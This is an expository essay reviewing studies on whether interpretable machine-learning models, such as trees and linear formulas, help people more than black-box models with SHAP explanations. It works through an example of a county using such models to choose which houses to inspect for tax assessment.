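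People predicted the AI's answer equally well whether the explanations showed similar meals or ingredients, getting 64% right. When they made the decisions themselves, accuracy again did not differ significantly overall. When the AI was wrong, however, people who had seen similar meals gave the right answer 63% of the time, significantly more than the 48% for those who had seen ingredients. Most people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar meals, while most of those who made decisions preferred the ingredients, even though these left them worse at catching errors.

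Buçinca and colleagues found a 15-point difference in how often people overcame the AI's mistakes, which a prediction task had not shown. They suggest that prediction tasks force people to study an explanation that they might ignore when making a decision. The tests that Bell and colleagues used could likewise miss a difference between trees, formulas and random forests. Their confusion ratings have the same weakness, since what people prefer or find clear may not be what helps them decide well.

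Realistic conditions can change the result even when the participants are professionals. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with the same three fraud analysts at an online retailer. The earlier study had found that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate. The new one used the real share of fraudulent orders (15% instead of 50%), measured mistakes by their cost and let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. Explanations made the analysts more confident but no longer improved their decisions, and those based on SHAP added about 16 seconds per order.

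Amarasinghe and colleagues also list the 2022 study among those whose participants lacked expertise in the field. That criticism seems too strong for the school survey, which recruited people who work in schools. It is fairer for the housing survey, in which people from the rental and leasing business stood in for tax assessors.

In discussing their study's limitations, Bell and colleagues cite the experiment with meals and accept that their own tasks may not reflect real decisions. They note that the participants had nothing at stake, because no teacher had a connection to a real student whose result the model was predicting. They also call for tests in more than two policy areas and for interviews to find out what confused people.

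## What the findings imply for choosing a model

Bell and colleagues mainly advise against relying on general rules about accuracy and explainability. They write that whether the two conflict depends on the accuracy metric, how one measures explainability, and where people will use the model.

Bell and colleagues first advise designers to match the explanation to the operator's task. Designers should also expect people to misread tree diagrams and formulas, and may need to train operators in basic ideas such as feature importance.

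The advice about matching has the best support, because the linear formula did well on one task and badly on the other. The case for training is weaker, because the study did not test training and participants misread the trees even after detailed instructions. A better diagram might help more than teaching people to read the existing one.

Bell and colleagues do not advocate "carte blanche" use of black-box models, and they say that developers remain responsible for transparency and fairness.

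### The arguments for each kind of model

The case for interpretable models usually combines three claims: they are about as accurate as black boxes, people understand them better, and post-hoc explanations can be wrong about what a black box does.

The study largely supports the claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, at least the older ones it tested. It casts doubt on the claim that people understand interpretable models better, though only for operators. It measured how well people used SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method, but not whether SHAP described the random forest correctly.

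If a simple formula predicts as well as a random forest, and an explanation of the forest might be wrong, an agency has a reason to choose the formula even if its staff find both equally easy to use. The survey results therefore count against a benefit many people expected from interpretable models, but they don't refute Rudin's conclusion, which rests mainly on the claims about accuracy and the reliability of explanations.

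The study only partly supports the opposite argument, that an agency should use a black box because it is more accurate and no harder to understand. The accuracy advantage was probably small even in housing, and the results on understanding depended on the display. The argument also holds only if no one but the operator needs to understand the model.

### Other experiments on understanding

An experiment with loan applicants gives interpretable models more credit. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. He divided them into four groups of 100:

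- One group received no explanation.
- One saw a points system, which was a logistic regression with whole-number weights and a threshold for approval.
- One saw a SHAP-style account of how much each feature had mattered to a neural network's decision.
- One saw counterfactuals for the same network, which gave the loan amount and the loan length at which the refusal would have become an approval.

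The neural network and the logistic regression were about equally accurate. Each test had two questions, and the table gives the average number of correct answers.

| Test | No explanation | Points system | SHAP-style | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this feature count for or against you? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How should you change your request? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
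| What if other details about you were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The SHAP-style explanation helped people see what had counted against them, but hardly helped them predict the effect of a change. It covered only the applicant's actual details, while the points system gave the rule behind the decision. Common sense was a poor substitute for that rule, because one correct answer was that asking for €3,500 would improve the chance of approval. The SHAP-style group still felt better able to fix their application than the group with no explanation (4.46 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale).

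The SHAP-style group's lead over the points-system group on the simplest test may be due to chance, since John-Mathews checked for differences only between each group and the group given no explanation. His results are compatible with the 2022 study, in which Bell and colleagues asked people how a model would classify a student or house as it stood, but never how the classification would change if a detail did.

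*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of how a model is displayed from the effect of the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear formula. Only some saw the formula's weights, so the "black box" was a simple model with its weights hidden. In the first two experiments, the formula used either two features or eight.

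People who saw a formula with two weights predicted its output best, while those who saw eight weights did worse than even people who saw none. This fits the 2022 survey's finding that formulas confused people, and it suggests that a readable model also has to be short.

Seeing the model's weights also made it harder for people to catch large errors. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the weights stayed closer to that inflated price in every experiment except the one, out of four, in which people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. In the last experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until a user asks for them, which an agency could do without giving up an interpretable model.

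In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) asked 201 medical students to rate explanations from five types of model from 1 to 7. About half rated models that predicted heart disease from a table of patient data. This group's median ratings were 6 for a decision tree, 5 for a random forest, 4 for linear regression, 3.5 for a support vector machine (another complex model) and 2 for a neural network, which came with no explanation.

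In this study, the random forest was more accurate than linear regression (78% against 63%), and the students rated it higher, although the usual trade-off chart puts linear regression first for explainability and the random forest near the bottom. However, the students did not see all of the forest's trees, which probably made it look simpler than it was. They also gave opinions instead of doing tasks, and the loan experiment shows how far people's confidence can differ from their scores.

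In a 2026 study, Rossberg and colleagues looked at the features instead of the model. They asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets. From the ten best predictors in each dataset, they chose the five that people understood best and trained models on those, and accuracy stayed high. They have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help users. Still, the approach addresses a problem that affects every type of model, since even a short decision tree is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the features it uses.

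### Knowing what a model does without knowing how it works

Bell and colleagues compare a black box to a television. The comparison fits an operator who only needs to know what the model will output. But an assessor can't tell from a list of houses whether the model picked them for a bad reason, whereas a fault in a television is usually visible to the viewer.

The study's tasks measure whether people know what a model relies on, but don't test whether the model should rely on it. For example, if the researchers had not removed zip codes from the housing data, an assessor could have scored perfectly on both tasks by predicting the model's output and correctly naming zip code as the top feature, even though the model relied on a close proxy for race.

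This alone does not favour interpretable models, because a ranking of features was enough to expose the problem, and black-box models can provide one too. Subtler problems are harder to find with a ranking. The housing data still included the average living area of the 15 closest houses, which may also reflect the neighbourhood. A developer can read the weight on that feature directly in a linear formula, but has to run tests on a random forest to find out how the feature affects different houses.

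Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by reading the model's formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. They write that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped them predict where the model would fail, although the same weights distracted their participants.

### Different people need different explanations

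*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* lists five uses for explanations, based on its authors' work on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profits. The table compares these uses with what the 2022 study measured.

| Who needs the explanation | What they need it for | Closest measure in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Finding errors, such as leaked answers or bias | None |
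| Policymakers and auditors | Judging whether the model's overall reasoning is acceptable | Naming the top feature |
| Operators | Deciding whether to act on a prediction | Predicting the output |
| Operators | Choosing the right kind of help or action | None |
| Affected people | Correcting bad data, appealing, or getting a better result next time | None |

The paper cites a pneumonia model as an example of how explanations can help developers find mistakes. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because its data did not show that they routinely received more intensive care. Explanations helped reveal the mistake, which could have been dangerous if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care.

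Operators, by contrast, need to recognize when a model is wrong. Suppose 5% of homes have a lead hazard, and 30% of the homes that a model flags have one. The model is six times better than choosing homes at random, but it is still wrong about seven of every ten homes it flags. Being able to predict that the model will flag a home doesn't help an inspector recognize those seven.

Some checks on a model do not require an explanation of how it works. Bell and colleagues found that the accuracy of their school models varied with students' sex and their parents' education, though they did not pursue the matter. A teacher looking at one student could not notice this, nor could an auditor who only read the formula. Detecting it requires comparing the model's errors across groups, which is equally possible with a black box.

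Stoyanovich also stresses in other work that different people need to understand these systems. With Jay Van Bavel and Tessa West, she wrote *The Imperative of Interpretable Machines* (2020), which the 2022 paper cites to support the view that operators in many policy settings need to understand the models they use. Her later work with Bell and Nov, *Think About the Stakeholders First*, starts from the people who need transparency and what they need it for. The 2022 result fits that approach because it gives a reason to test explanations on their intended users instead of judging explainability by the type of model.

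### Whether post-hoc explanations are accurate

Rudin's remaining objection is that a post-hoc explanation may not match the model. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) gives the example of a patient denied treatment because of a model's racial bias, while the explanation points to something else. Bell and colleagues acknowledge related criticisms, including that post-hoc methods often only approximate the model and that adversaries may be able to manipulate them.

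Crook and colleagues reply that researchers can test explanations for accuracy, and that some methods pass. They add that even an incomplete explanation can expose a defect, such as a model's reliance on something irrelevant. But their defence mostly concerns methods that use a model's internal structure, and many of their examples are neural networks that process images. They accept that Rudin's worry may be justified for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

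Selbæk and Hammer's 2026 experiment is closer to the policy setting because it used tabular data. They tested whether the contributions SHAP assigns to features are enough to rebuild a model's predictions. For each feature, they averaged the contributions across cases with similar values to get a curve, then added the curves together to make a new predictor. Its AUC was 0.895, close to the black boxes' 0.917. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, and that their evidence leans against Rudin's position.

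The same results also support her in one respect. The additive model they trained directly on the data did slightly better than SHAP's curves, so someone content with the curves could use that model instead of the black box. The curves also cannot show interactions between features, so they leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate.

An average over many cases is also weak evidence of whether the explanation of one disputed decision is right. SHAP's contributions always add up to the prediction, but that doesn't show they are correct, because invented contributions could have the same total. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their score does not settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit a model, contest its decisions and find out how to change them.

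A linear formula can provide a similar breakdown without this problem. Take the hypothetical student from earlier, whose risk was 0.67, and suppose the average student has a grade of 12, 6 absences and 0.2 failed classes. The formula gives that average student a risk of 0.38. Multiplying each weight by this student's distance from the average gives

0.38 (average) + 0.15 (grade) + 0.06 (absences) + 0.08 (failed class) = 0.67.

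These contributions come directly from the model's arithmetic, but participants in the 2022 survey saw the formula without them. The formula's poor results on output prediction may therefore be due more to how it was displayed than to linear models themselves, and a formula shown with these contributions might do as well as the forest with SHAP.

### A choice for the housing agency

In the earlier example of 1,000 houses and 250 inspections, a county that chose the random forest over the Lasso formula would make about eight fewer wasted visits. At an assumed $150 per visit, that is worth about $1,200, plus any extra tax from the eight additional expensive houses it would find.

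The county then has to consider who will question the model. It uses the model only to choose which houses to visit, and an assessor sets the value afterwards. A homeowner can therefore dispute the valuation using facts about the house, which a loan applicant refused by an automated decision cannot do. But a formula makes it easier to answer residents, who may still ask why assessors keep visiting their neighbourhood and not another, and the county's lawyers, who will want to know whether any feature is a proxy for race.

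The formula looks like the better starting point, given a gap of eight houses. The county should show assessors a breakdown for each house, show the full list of weights only on request, and flag houses with unusual features. It should also try an additive model, which might recover some of the eight houses and still be readable.

Before committing, the county could run a pilot in which its own assessors use both the formula and a black box. The pilot should include houses the models get wrong and measure how often assessors catch the mistakes. It should also include a current pretrained model, which might beat the formula by much more than the forest did. If the black box found 40 more of the expensive houses than the formula did, instead of eight more, and assessors caught its errors just as often, it would probably be worth the extra work of checking it for bias.
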